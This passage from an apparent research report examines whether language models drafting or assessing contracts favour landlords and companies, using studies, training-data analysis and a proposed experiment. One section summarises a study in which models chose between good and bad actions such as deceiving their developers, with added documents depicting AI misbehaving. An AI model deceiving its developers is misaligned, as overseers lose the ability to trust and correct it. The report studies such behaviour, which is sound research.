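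The terms look worse by European standards. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) lists categories of unfair terms, based on EU consumer law, for a model to use in classifying clauses. The Fun App terms fall into at least three of them because the company can change the contract on its own, the choice of California law doesn't preserve the mandatory protections of the user's home country, and people accept the contract merely by using the app.

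Much of this probably shouldn't count against GPT-4, because the request more or less reveals whose side to take. Companies write terms of service, so whoever asks for them is almost certainly the company. A lease is a better test because either the landlord or the tenant might ask for one.

In the software licence prompt, an individual, Alice, owns the software, and the customer is a company called Small Corp. GPT-4 gave Alice the usual vendor's form. Small Corp. may not modify, resell or reverse engineer the software, and it gets the software "AS IS" apart from a promise that Alice has the right to license it. If GPT-4 had simply preferred companies to individuals, it should have written terms more favourable to Small Corp. It seems instead to have copied the form that goes with the vendor's role. Repeat players wrote most such forms, so they would usually benefit, but an individual acting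 as vendor can benefit too.

### Missing safeguards in clauses from small models

A much larger study, *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026), tested newer models on single clauses. It used four lightweight models, the small and cheap kind that a company might build into a high-volume drafting tool. The prompts covered 22 types of clause from technology contracts, such as indemnities, warranties and data use. For each type, they targeted 34 possible failures in three settings: a business dealing with another business, with a consumer or with a government. That made 2,244 prompts per model. Some generations failed, so the results cover 8,869 clauses across the four models.

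Each clause received nine scores from 1 to 5, for qualities such as legal soundness, completeness and the allocation of risk. A 1 means the clause is ready to use, a 3 that it is ambiguous or risky, a 4 that it is highly problematic and perhaps unenforceable, and a 5 that it is likely to end in litigation. The clause's final level is its worst score:

R(x) = max s_d(x), taken over the nine dimensions d.

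A clause with eight 1s and one 4 is therefore at level 4, although its average is only 1.33. Narayanan and Singh chose this rule because good grammar can't make up for an illegal waiver.

| Model | Level 1, all settings | Level 4–5, business customers | Level 4–5, consumers | Level 4–5, government | Level 4–5, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
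| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.1% | 29.9% | 21.4% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 22.8% | 31.3% | 22.2% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 25.7% | 32.9% | 24.8% | 27.9% |

Only seven clauses reached level 5. Consumer clauses did worst overall, with 27.2% at level 4, compared with 22.0% for business customers and 19.3% for governments. Narayanan and Singh attribute this mainly to "over-aggressive risk transfer", meaning clauses that push too much risk onto the consumer. They list broad disclaimers, weak remedies and powers for the company to change the terms on its own. Their examples of problematic wording include "User waives all legal claims permanently" and "Provider shall not be liable for any damages under any circumstances."

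The paper doesn't report how many clauses lacked a consumer-law safeguard or an exception to a limit on liability. The 27.2% figure doesn't measure this, because it includes clauses with unrelated defects and excludes clauses at level 3, some of which may have lacked a safeguard.

One of their examples shows how an omission can favour the drafter. GPT-5.4 Nano, the strongest of the four, wrote a clause limiting the provider's liability to the fees paid under the agreement. Such terms are common and don't look harsh, but this one had no exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality or infringement of intellectual property. Suppose a customer pays $200 and loses $10,000 because the provider lied. On the wording alone, they could recover only $200. A court might well refuse to apply the cap to fraud, but a customer who trusts the contract may never go to court. This omission is more harmful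 than silence about repairs in a lease, because the clause takes away a right that the missing exceptions would have partly restored.

Some of the defects hurt the drafter instead. An absolute exclusion of liability may be void, leaving the company that relies on it with no protection. Another of the examples, "Disputes shall be resolved appropriately between the parties", helps neither side. The levels measure legal risk, so a model that wrote equally careless clauses for both sides could score as badly as one that always favoured companies.

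The rates also depend on imperfect judges. Three language models scored each clause and ranked one another's assessments, and the top-ranked assessment became the result. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also under test, but it came last on both overall measures, so its role as a judge doesn't seem to have improved its results. People reviewed about a tenth of the clauses, but Narayanan and Singh don't report how often these reviewers agreed with the models. Taking the worst of nine scores magnifies mistakes. If a judge wrongly gave a 4 on 3% of the scores, and the mistakes were independent, about 24% of flawless clauses would end up at level 4. Real mistakes would probably cluster, which would lower that figure. Still, the comparisons between models and settings are safer than the absolute rates. The prompts were also designed to provoke failures, so ordinary requests might produce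 fewer.

### Thirty provisions for a commercial lease

The lease provisions in Snell's advice experiment are another example of model-drafted terms. She drafted them with Claude so that ChatGPT wouldn't be advising on its own text, and she describes them as relatively neutral. She wanted ChatGPT to base its recommendations to renegotiate on its training rather than on blatantly bad wording.

The table sorts the 30 provisions by who takes on a duty or a restriction. A condition on using a right, such as giving notice to renew, doesn't count as either. The classification is this report's, not Snell's, and covers a single sample.

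| Who is burdened | Number | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant only | 12 | Base rent, security deposit, permitted use, operating expenses, insurance, default, signs, hazardous materials, subordination to mortgages, staying past the end of the lease, surrender of the premises, building rules |
| Landlord only | 4 | Quiet enjoyment, option to renew, first offer of extra space, parking |
| Both | 14 | Maintenance, alterations, indemnities, assignment and subletting, landlord's entry, compliance with laws, relocation, premises, term, events beyond a party's control, disputes, notices, governing law, entire agreement |

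A few of these classifications are debatable. The default clause gives the tenant written notice and time to fix some failures, and the parking clause lets the landlord decide where the tenant parks. Moving both clauses to the last row would change the counts to 11, 3 and 16.

The lease has three times as many tenant-only provisions as landlord-only ones, but that doesn't prove it favours the landlord, because a landlord's main duty is to hand over the space, which takes one clause, while a tenant must pay for it and look after it for years. The wording is more informative. The tenant must pay rent "without any setoff or deduction", so it can't hold money back when the landlord neglects a repair. The tenant indemnifies the landlord for any claim arising from its use of the premises, but the landlord indemnifies the tenant only for negligence or wilful misconduct. The default clause covers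 only the tenant's defaults. As in GPT-4's residential lease, no provision requires the landlord to return the deposit.

Other clauses protect the tenant. The landlord's consent to an assignment or sublease "shall not be unreasonably withheld", and the landlord must give reasonable notice before entering, except in an emergency. If the landlord moves the tenant to another part of the building, it must pay the reasonable costs of the move and fit out the new space to much the same standard. The lease ranks behind the landlord's mortgage, but the tenant has to sign the lender's paperwork only if the lender agrees not to disturb the tenancy.

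Counting clauses one at a time can also miss how they work together. The maintenance clause looks balanced, because the landlord maintains the structure and the tenant maintains the interior. But the operating expenses clause charges the tenant its share of the landlord's costs for "maintenance, repair, and replacement" of the building, so when the landlord has the roof repaired, the tenants pay for much of the work.

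Overall, the provisions lean towards the landlord, though many landlords' forms would be harsher. Calling them "relatively neutral" is fair by comparison with the market, but too generous by comparison with a lease that two equally strong parties might have negotiated. Snell and Claude wrote the provisions together, and she wanted them to be neutral, so they aren't a clean example of what a model does by default. They do suggest that someone who starts from standard wording and tries to be fair may still end up with a lease that favours the landlord.

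### Does naming a side change the draft?

The obvious experiment is to request the same contract once with no side stated and once for each party, then compare the drafts. No published study appears to have done this. The closest example is a single conversation that Williams constructed, in which Alice sells Bob a used car for $5,000.

GPT-4's first draft included a clause selling the car "as is" and disclaiming all warranties, although nobody had asked for one. When Alice and Bob asked what the clause meant, GPT-4 said it was standard in many used car sales and protected the seller. They then asked for an alternative that "gives Bob more protection". GPT-4 wrote a 30-day warranty against undisclosed mechanical defects, under which Alice would pay up to $1,000 for repairs, and pointed out that this was worse for her.

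So GPT-4 could write a term for the buyer as soon as someone asked for one. But the example is weak evidence about its default. The conversation began with "I want to sell my used car", which indicated that GPT-4 was helping the seller. The disclaimer may also have mattered less to Bob than it seems, because American sales law generally implies a warranty of ordinary quality only when the seller is a dealer in such goods. And neither Alice nor Bob is a repeat player. The disclaimer favoured the seller, but GPT-4 may have included it only because private sellers usually do.

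Small choices of wording in a request can also hint at a side. Williams asked for a supply contract "for Bob's Grocery LLC to purchase" avocados, and the draft gives the grocer 30 days to pay, free delivery and the right to reject poor fruit. GPT-4 could have read "for" as naming its client. But the request for a residential lease was also "for Bob Brown", the tenant, and that draft still gave Bob all the duties. The lease is the best hint in the 13 contracts that the usual form can outweigh the wording of the request, though it is only one draft from an old model.

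A proper test would generate many leases drafted for the tenant, for the landlord and with no side assigned, then count the terms that favour the landlord. If the tenant's drafts averaged 4 such terms, the landlord's 14 and the unassigned ones 12, the model's default would be (12 − 4) / (14 − 4) = 80% of the way from the tenant's version to the landlord's. The researcher would also need the legal default as a separate baseline, since the midpoint between a mild draft for the tenant and an extreme one for the landlord isn't neutral. Omissions would matter as much as harsh terms, so the test would need to count both.

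A model could also ask what each party needs before drafting. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) gives a model duties to both sides of a negotiation and has it work out their interests from a short conversation. That study concerns negotiation, so it doesn't show what a model writes when given a one-line request for a lease.

### Who drafts without a lawyer?

How much a model's default matters depends on who uses it and for which documents. Nenadic (2026), in *The New Era of Lawyerless Contracting*, reports that there is little evidence on how people draft contracts with AI. There is better evidence on an older technology, online generators that assemble documents from prewritten clauses. According to *Overcoming Language Barriers* (2025), Pan and colleagues examined nearly 50,000 privacy policies for Google Play apps and found that generators had probably produced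 20.1% of them. Nenadic and his co-researchers put the share at 18% for Swiss websites, with smaller sites more likely to use a generator.

These users are mostly the party that supplies the form, and the same is probably true of many people who ask chatbots for contracts. In an OpenAI report, *Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT*, Wadman (2026) estimates that at least 4 million people used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start or run a business. Legal and compliance work made up 10% of the uses, both for people who already had a business and for those planning one. The report doesn't count contracts separately, and the category could include anything from a lease to a question about permits.

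People with a legal dispute seem to want documents other than contracts, since somebody else has usually written the contract by then. In a UK survey, JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, 233 of the 1,428 people who had recently had a dispute had discussed it with a chatbot. They commonly asked it to draft complaints and emails.

If this pattern holds for contracts generally, a default that favours the drafter will often give users what they want, at the expense of a tenant or customer who isn't part of the conversation. A small landlord could give tenants a one-sided lease without intending to, much as landlords in Philadelphia did by buying a shared form. Defaults can also spread widely. Nenadic reports that Apple's standard licence applies to close to a million apps because their developers haven't replaced it with their own.

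Freelancers are an important exception, because they may ask a model for a contract and get one that favours the other side. GPT-4's consulting agreement requires Alice, the consultant, to keep the company's information confidential but doesn't require the company to do the same for her, and it sets no deadline for paying her. Its gardening contract, where the client is another individual, has a monthly payment date and a 10% late fee. With only one draft of each, the difference could easily be due to chance. But a consultant who doesn't know that contracts usually set a payment date has no reason to ask for one.

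## Is the training text the cause?

The lease that GPT-4 wrote for Bob Brown read like a landlord's form with most of the terms removed, perhaps because landlords and their lawyers had written most of the leases in its training text. Kolt offered a similar explanation for GPT-3's mistakes about terms that protect consumers. Nobody seems to have tested this idea on contracts by changing a model's training text, and several other causes could produce the same results.

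### How much contract text do models learn from?

The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so the best evidence comes from open datasets. Developers build most of these from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of it into 24 formats. One format, "legal notices", covers terms of service, disclaimers, privacy policies and licences. It made up 0.6% of the text, compared with 22.9% for personal blogs and 11.5% for product pages. The legal notices still came to 1.2 billion tokens, enough for 120,000 contracts of 10,000 tokens each.

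Developers often filter the text again to keep the pages that seem most useful for training, which reduces the share of legal notices. It fell to 0.2% under a filter that selects educational pages and to 0.1% under one that selects text resembling chatbot conversations. The second filter also raised the share of question-and-answer forums from 0.8% to 2.6% and that of comment sections from 8.3% to 12.4%. A model trained on the filtered text might learn less about contracts from reading them and more from people discussing them, though most forum posts aren't about contracts.

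Some developers may add legal text on purpose. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building training datasets, covers more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl. It lists law among the least represented subjects and recommends adding company filings and court records. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), in *Pile of Law*, had already collected about 256 GB of legal text, including:

| Source | Size | Who wrote most of it |
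|---|---|---|
| US court opinions | 79 GB | Judges |
| US court filings | 70 GB | Lawyers for both sides |
| Atticus contracts | 42 GB | Companies and their lawyers |
| EDGAR contracts | 14 GB | Companies and their lawyers |
| US state codes | 9 GB | Legislatures |
| Reddit legal advice forums | 0.4 GB | Members of the public |
| Credit card agreements | 0.09 GB | Banks |
| Terms of service | 0.002 GB | Online companies |

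Contracts make up about 22% of the collection, but almost none of them are consumer forms. The two large contract sources outweigh the credit card agreements and terms of service by nearly 600 to 1, and the collection has only 50 terms of service. *CUAD* (2021) introduced a set of labelled contracts from EDGAR, the Securities and Exchange Commission's online database of company filings. It describes them as more complicated and heavily negotiated than contracts in general. Consumer forms probably outnumber negotiated contracts on the open web, but a developer who adds a collection like this one to its training text could reverse the balance.

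Both kinds of source have large gaps. Small firms' supply agreements rarely go online, and neither do leases from which the tenant got a clause removed. Most signed residential leases are also private, so the leases that a web crawler finds are more likely to be blank templates, many from landlord associations and websites that sell forms. Emails in which one side asks for a change and the other agrees are even scarcer, so a model has few examples of how people negotiate a standard form.

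Other text, such as statutes, guides like Shelter's and posts by angry customers, pushes models in the opposite direction because it describes rights that a company's form leaves out. For *Pile of Law*, Henderson and colleagues kept only Reddit posts with at least one answer that had more than eight net upvotes, to reduce wrong advice.

Text written for the other side, such as tenants' guides, may affect a model's answers more than the contracts it drafts. A tenants' guide explains the law but contains few lease clauses to copy, so a model mostly learns from it how to answer questions about tenants' rights. The model could therefore describe a landlord's repair duties correctly when asked, but leave them out when it drafts a lease.

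### Do filters remove the fine print?

Some developers have tried to remove website boilerplate from training data. The best-known attempt is C4, a dataset of about 750 GB that Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues made from a single Common Crawl snapshot (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a larger successor, the C4 rules dropped lines containing "terms-of-use" or "cookie policy" statements. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists six trigger phrases, including "terms of use" and "privacy policy", but describes the rule as removing whole documents rather than single lines.

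If the rule deleted whole documents, it would remove a large share of online contracts, along with any page whose footer linked to a privacy policy. The FineWeb team found that the rule removed less than 0.5% of the text, which fits the deletion of lines much better.

A line on a web page is often a whole paragraph, so even this version removes some clauses. For example, it removes an arbitration clause that contains the phrase "Terms of Use" but keeps the same clause if the company writes "Terms of Service", which isn't on the survey's list. The rule therefore removes parts of online contracts fairly arbitrarily, and nothing about it should make it more likely to keep the terms that protect customers.

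The FineWeb team kept this rule. Other developers didn't use it, and the line filters in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) target menus, counters and calls to action instead. Wettig and colleagues cleaned their sample with RefinedWeb's rules, so their 0.6% figure doesn't show how much legal text would remain under C4's rules. NVIDIA's data-preparation software still includes a rule adapted from C4, according to its documentation for *nemo_curator.stages.text.modifiers.string.c4*.

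Removing duplicates could have a larger effect on what a model learns. For C4, Raffel and colleagues kept only one copy of each repeated three-sentence passage. If 700 of 1,000 leases contained an identical three-sentence clause charging the tenant for repairs, and the other 300 each put the duty on the landlord in their own words, this step would leave one copy of the landlord-friendly clause and all 300 tenant-friendly ones.

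Real boilerplate is less uniform than this. *Privacy at Scale* (2020), which describes a collection drawn from 1.1 million web pages with privacy policies, notes that a few policies differed only in the name of the organisation or website. A passage that includes the company's name won't exactly match another company's version, so removing exact duplicates leaves both copies in. Still, a term can be much more or less common in training data than in the contracts people sign, and counts like Boyack's measure only how common it is in those contracts.

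### How a common clause becomes the default

Suppose landlords wrote 90% of the leases in the training data and tenants' groups wrote the other 10%. Landlords charge the tenant for repairs in 70% of their leases, and tenants' groups do so in 10% of theirs. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly, but has no clue who is drafting the next lease, should give the clause this probability:

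P(term) = Σ P(drafter) × P(term given drafter)

= (0.9 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.64

What the model writes depends on how the software uses this probability. If the software picks options at random in proportion to their probabilities, about 64 of every 100 leases will have the clause. If it always picks the most likely option, as Kolt set GPT-3 to do, all 100 will. The second method makes a common term universal even though the model has no bias toward landlords. Actual models choose pieces of words, not whole clauses, and chatbots usually choose with some randomness, so their drafts should fall somewhere between these two results.

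The probability that the clause appears changes when the user says who is drafting the lease. It rises to 70% for a landlord's lease and drops to 10% for one from a tenants' group. For the tenants' group, a model that always picks the most likely option leaves the clause out every time.

A hint about who is drafting the lease can be enough to change whether the clause is included. Suppose the request contains a phrase that is ten times as common in leases by tenants' groups as in leases by landlords. The odds that a landlord is drafting fall from 9:1 to 9:10, a probability of about 47%. The clause's probability is now (0.47 × 0.7) + (0.53 × 0.1), or about 38%, so it is more likely to be omitted than included. This may be one reason why small changes to a prompt can produce large changes in an answer.

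The same arithmetic makes the cause hard to see from the output alone. If landlords' share of the training leases fell from 90% to 70%, the clause's probability would drop from 64% to 52%, but a model that always chose the likeliest option would keep writing it. If the share fell to 60%, the probability would be 46% and the model would leave the clause out. A researcher who only read the drafts could conclude that the first change had no effect and the second had a large one. Measuring the probabilities directly would avoid this mistake.

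The formula describes a model continuing the text of a lease. But someone who asks a chatbot for a lease is giving an instruction, and post-training affects which of the many drafters in the training data the model imitates. The formula also leaves out anything the model has learned about fairness or law from other kinds of text.

### Other explanations for the same results

Pretraining text is one of at least five possible explanations when a model appears to favour the party that drafted the contract. The explanations make different predictions, so a researcher can tell them apart.

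| Explanation | What a researcher should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The skew is present before post-training and changes when the pretraining text changes |
| The contract in the prompt | The skew shrinks when the same clause appears in a contract that favours the other side |
| Post-training | The skew appears or grows after post-training |
| A flaw in the test | The skew disappears when the researcher rewords or reverses the questions |
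| Accurate prediction | The model's estimates match how common the terms really are |

Kolt gave three explanations for GPT-3's results. The first was its training data. About 82% of it came from two collections of web pages, which probably included many terms of service. The second was bias from the prompt. In terms of service, the one clause that helps the customer may be surrounded by many that don't, and a system that predicts text might follow the pattern of those other clauses. The third was that the pro-consumer questions were harder.

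Kolt also asked GPT-3 all 200 questions without the contract excerpts, and those answers could help separate the first two explanations. If the gap between pro-company and pro-consumer questions was just as large without the excerpts, the surrounding clauses can't have caused it. If the gap was much smaller, the training data would look less important. However, GPT-3 did not do much better than guessing without the excerpts, which leaves less room for any gap.

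The kind of post-training that today's assistants get can't explain Kolt's result, because the version of GPT-3 he used hadn't had it. It could explain some later results, such as GPT-4 Turbo's slightly weaker advice to individuals and GPT-4's sparse leases. Both models had been post-trained, and nobody has compared them with the same models before post-training. Outside researchers usually can't make that comparison, because companies rarely release those earlier versions of their best models.

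Flaws in a test can also produce an apparent skew. GPT-3 did worse when Kolt made his questions more formal, and newer models tend to answer "no" to some legal questions. Neither problem depends on who wrote the contracts in the training data.

Accurate prediction is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because it produces the same output as a bias whenever most real contract terms favour companies. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, dealt with this problem well in another field. They asked 11 models to estimate salaries for jobs in US government records, and compared 495 pairs of jobs. The jobs in each pair matched on occupation, state, industry, wage level and other characteristics, but only one had a title related to AI.

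In the records, the AI jobs paid 2.66% more. When the researchers changed only the job title, the models' pay estimates rose by 10.17%. Part of that increase reflects the real difference in pay, and the rest, about 7.3% (1.1017 / 1.0266 = 1.073), is exaggeration, so the models had apparently learned a true pattern and overstated it. In an earlier experiment, AI appeared in 75% of the models' recommendation lists on topics such as investments and careers. Trabelsi and colleagues called this "prominence" rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such a list.

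A researcher could do the same with contracts. Boyack found that 66 of 100 companies required arbitration. The researcher could describe Boyack's sample to a model and ask it to estimate that number. An estimate of 90 would exaggerate in the companies' favour, but 66 would be accurate, however much consumers dislike arbitration. The researcher should also ask about terms that help customers, such as refund rights, because a model that overestimates how often all common terms appear would overestimate some of those too.

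### What other fields show about training text

A model's choice of service provider when it writes code is a close parallel to its choice of whose contract form to use. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven models to write code for 30 purposes, such as speech recognition, that need an outside service. The prompts for new code did not name a provider. The researchers used the Gini index to measure how unevenly each model chose between providers. The index is 0 if a model uses all providers equally, and 0.8 if it always chooses the same one out of five. The median score was 0.80, and the favourites were mostly Google and Amazon.

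The models also changed code that users had already written. In one case, a researcher on the study asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a program that used a free tool for speech recognition, and Gemini replaced the tool with Google's paid service. Other companies' models also favored Google. DeepSeek-V2.5, from a Chinese company, used Google in 98.6% of its answers on speech recognition. DeepSeek has no obvious reason to promote Google, so examples of Google's service in the training data are a more likely explanation than self-promotion by Google.

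That is still a guess about the cause, because Zhang and colleagues measured the models' choices without changing the training data. The Gini index also doesn't separate bias from accurate prediction, since programmers may really use one service most of the time. The changes to existing code suggest a check for contracts. A researcher could ask a model to correct the spelling in a lease that favours the tenant, then see whether any of the terms change.

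The best causal evidence is about how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most of its discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one, such as deceiving its developers.

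| Text the model learned from | Bad choices, questions with matching added documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not the second, so the drop from 40% to 6% in the second column shows that the good examples also affected answers to new questions. The effect lasted after all four models went through the same post-training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This is strong evidence that a small part of the pretraining text can change what a model later chooses, at least for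 models of this size.

The evidence about bad examples is much weaker. The rise from 45% to 51% only brought the model to about chance, which is 50% on these two-option questions, and its score on the new questions didn't rise. After post-training, the model that had read about AI behaving badly even did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. If contracts work the same way, adding more one-sided leases to a corpus that already has plenty might have very little effect, while adding fair ones could have a large effect.

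But contracts may not work the same way. The artificial documents described how AI systems behave, which is also what the test measured. A lease describes what landlords and tenants must do and doesn't suggest how an AI should advise either of them. The researchers also wrote around 2,800 documents for each matching question, far more than the web is likely to contain about any one problem with a lease. The total amounts are more similar, since legal notices made up 0.6% of the web sample in *Organize the Web*, compared with the 1% that Tice and colleagues added.

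Other researchers have changed a model's values without training a new one from scratch. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B on an additional 2,500 to 5,000 documents or conversations that favoured animals. The experiments tested whether documents change a model's behaviour more broadly than example conversations do. The paper also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that artificial documents can strongly affect a model's beliefs and that those beliefs affect its behaviour.

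The animal experiments have a problem that a contract study would have to avoid. The model trained on whole documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, 27 times as many as the model trained on conversations. The second model learned from only about 0.19 million because its training counted just the assistant's short replies. This makes it hard to tell whether the format or the amount of text made the difference.

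### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would be to train several versions of a model on text that differs only in the contracts it includes. The first version would train on an unmodified open corpus. For the second, researchers would replace the standard forms written by companies and landlords with the same amount of unrelated text, much as Tice and colleagues replaced discussion of AI.

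The second version alone wouldn't be enough, because a model that has read few contracts will probably be worse at understanding them, whichever side it is helping. A third version should therefore include as many contracts as the first, in the same legal style, but with many of the one-sided terms rewritten to favour the other party. Comparing the first and third versions would show how the model is affected by which side the contracts favour, with little change in how much it knows about contracts.

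Finding the right documents would take some work. Wettig and colleagues have released their classifier, whose format labels matched a much larger model's confident labels about 92% of the time. But its category of legal notices includes privacy policies, as well as open-source licences that give users generous rights, and it may have put some leases in other categories. Researchers would need a second classifier to identify who wrote each contract, and lawyers to check a sample of its decisions.

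The researchers would test every version before and after identical post-training. The main test would be a paired-role test, with the same lease and wording for the landlord and the tenant. Half of the clauses should favour the landlord and half the tenant. The researchers should also ask some questions in reverse, so that they don't mistake a tendency to answer "no" for a tendency to side with landlords.

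Lawyers would write a checklist of useful advice for each role. For the void repair clause in Massachusetts, they might note for the tenant that the clause is unenforceable, that the landlord must repair the building, and that the tenant has a limited right to deduct the cost from the rent. For the landlord, they would include the risk of relying on such a clause and a lawful replacement. Other lawyers would then mark how much of the checklist each answer covered, without knowing which model had written it.

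One side's list might be harder, so human lawyers should answer the same questions to provide a baseline. The skew score is the gap between the landlord's and the tenant's marks for the model, minus the same gap for the lawyers:

Skew = (landlord's mark − tenant's mark) for the model − (landlord's mark − tenant's mark) for lawyers

Here is an example with invented results:

| Who gave the advice | Landlord's list covered | Tenant's list covered | Gap | Skew |
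|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lawyers | 90% | 85% | 5 | 0 |
| Model with ordinary training text | 80% | 60% | 20 | 15 |
| Model without company-written forms | 70% | 60% | 10 | 5 |
| Model with rewritten forms | 80% | 75% | 5 | 0 |

Removing the forms cuts the skew from 15 points to 5, but only because the model gets worse at helping landlords. The tenant's advice does not improve. Rewriting the forms removes the skew and improves the tenant's advice by 15 points. Skew scores alone would hide this difference, so a study should also report the marks for both sides.

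The test would need a fairly large number of clauses. If the change in the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 30 points across clauses, 100 clauses would give a standard error of 3 points and a margin of error of about 6. That would be enough to detect the 10-point fall in the example, but not a fall of 4 or 5. Two models trained on the same text can also differ by chance, so each version needs more than one training run.

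Researchers could also run the drafting comparison suggested earlier on the same models, measuring the probability of each important clause as well as counting the clauses in the drafts. They could then ask the models to estimate how common each term is. If the first version's estimates were accurate but its advice to tenants was still worse, accurate prediction alone would not explain the worse advice.

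Each of the models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Three versions with three runs each would need about 180,000 hours, or $360,000 if an hour costs $2. That is a lot for a law school but very little for a large AI company. Changing only the last part of pretraining, sometimes called midtraining, would cost less. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good examples by adding them only during the final 10% or so of training. This method could add rewritten contracts, but it couldn't remove what the model had already learned from the originals.

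Researchers could start with much smaller models. Wettig and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion parameters in 183 hours each, so training about a hundred of them would take as much compute as training one of the larger models. Models this small would be too weak to advise a tenant properly, but researchers could use them to measure how quickly the probability of a landlord-friendly clause changes as the share of landlords' leases in the training text falls.

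A clear change in the skew would be good evidence that company-written contracts contribute to it, at least in models of that size. If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because training text with no landlords' leases would still include court opinions, news stories and forum posts about what such leases contain.

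## Should a model call a term reasonable because it is common?

A model could mislead someone by calling a clause reasonable, even if it has accurate information about how common the clause is. "Reasonable" can mean that a term is customary in the trade, that the law permits it, that ordinary people think it fair, or that informed parties would agree to it. People who ask a chatbot whether a clause is reasonable rarely say which meaning they intend, and different meanings can lead to conflicting answers.

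### Four answers about one clause

Suppose an online shop's terms send every dispute to arbitration and bar class actions. The shop then overcharges 100,000 customers by $30 each. Hardly anyone will start an arbitration over $30, so the shop will probably keep most of the $3 million, which a class action might have recovered.

| Meaning of "reasonable" | Does the clause qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
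| Customary | Yes, among large American consumer companies | About two-thirds of the companies in Boyack's survey had each part of it |
| Permitted by law | Usually in the US, probably not in the EU | Courts in the two places apply different tests |
| Fair in the eyes of ordinary people | Unclear | People would first have to understand what the clause does |
| What informed parties would agree to | Doubtful | Companies seldom use arbitration clauses in contracts with other businesses |

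The legal answer also depends on the type of contract. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court stopped California from applying its rule against many class-action waivers in consumer contracts. But Furth-Matzkin notes that federal law bans arbitration clauses in home mortgages. Coble writes in *Strange and Unenforceable Lease Terms* that a lease clause requiring arbitration first may be valid, while one that rules out a jury trial is unenforceable in Georgia and California.

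The last row is open to argument, since well-informed shoppers might accept the clause if it lowered prices enough.

In everyday speech, "reasonable" seems to mix what is usual with what is desirable. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked over 200 people about 13 quantities, such as how many weeks late a building project might run. Their "reasonable" figures fell between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal, according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026). So a customer who is told that a clause is reasonable will probably think it is more than just common.

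### Legal tests of fairness

In the EU, *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993) covers terms in consumer contracts that the customer had no chance to negotiate. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes "a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations" to the consumer's detriment. Freie Universität Berlin's *Unfair Contract Terms* explains that a company claiming to have negotiated a term must prove it. The definition of unfairness does not include how common a term is. Courts consider all the circumstances, so a company could point out that its competitors use the same clause, but that also suggests its customers could not avoid it.

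An annex to the directive lists terms that may be unfair, including some arbitration clauses. The list is only indicative, so a court still has to assess the clause. Some member states, however, have stricter lists.

In *Aziz* (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage, the EU's Court of Justice told national courts to ask how a term compares with the rules that would apply without it, and whether a company dealing fairly could have expected the consumer to accept it in individual negotiations. Courts therefore compare the term with the legal default and a negotiated contract, not with terms common in the market.

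American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term even if the customer signed the contract. *Substituting Invalid Contract Terms* groups this rule with minimum wages and limits on interest rates, which people also can't waive. Courts usually look for both an unfair process, such as hidden wording or a lack of real choice, and an unfair result.

Custom matters more in American law than in the EU test. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a federal appeals court asked whether terms were extreme "according to the mores and business practices of the time and place". This makes a common term harder to challenge, but courts can still strike it down. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's highest court rejected a warranty disclaimer that all the major American carmakers used, partly because buyers couldn't get better terms from any of them.

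Custom counts most directly between people in the same trade. American sales law recognises a "usage of trade", a practice so regular that the parties can expect each other to follow it. Courts use such practices to interpret contracts. In *Hurst v. W.J. Lake* (1932), a seller promised horse-meat scraps with at least 50% protein, but some fell just short. Oregon's Supreme Court let the seller rely on a custom of treating 49.5% as 50%.

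Both parties in that case dealt in the scraps, so both could have known the custom. Even between traders, a clear written term normally overrides a custom. A tenant isn't in the business of letting flats, and a clause in most leases may reflect only what landlords want. Hearing that a term is usual in the trade can therefore help a scrap dealer work out what a contract means, but a tenant mainly learns from it what the next landlord will probably ask for.

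### Do models judge reasonableness as people do?

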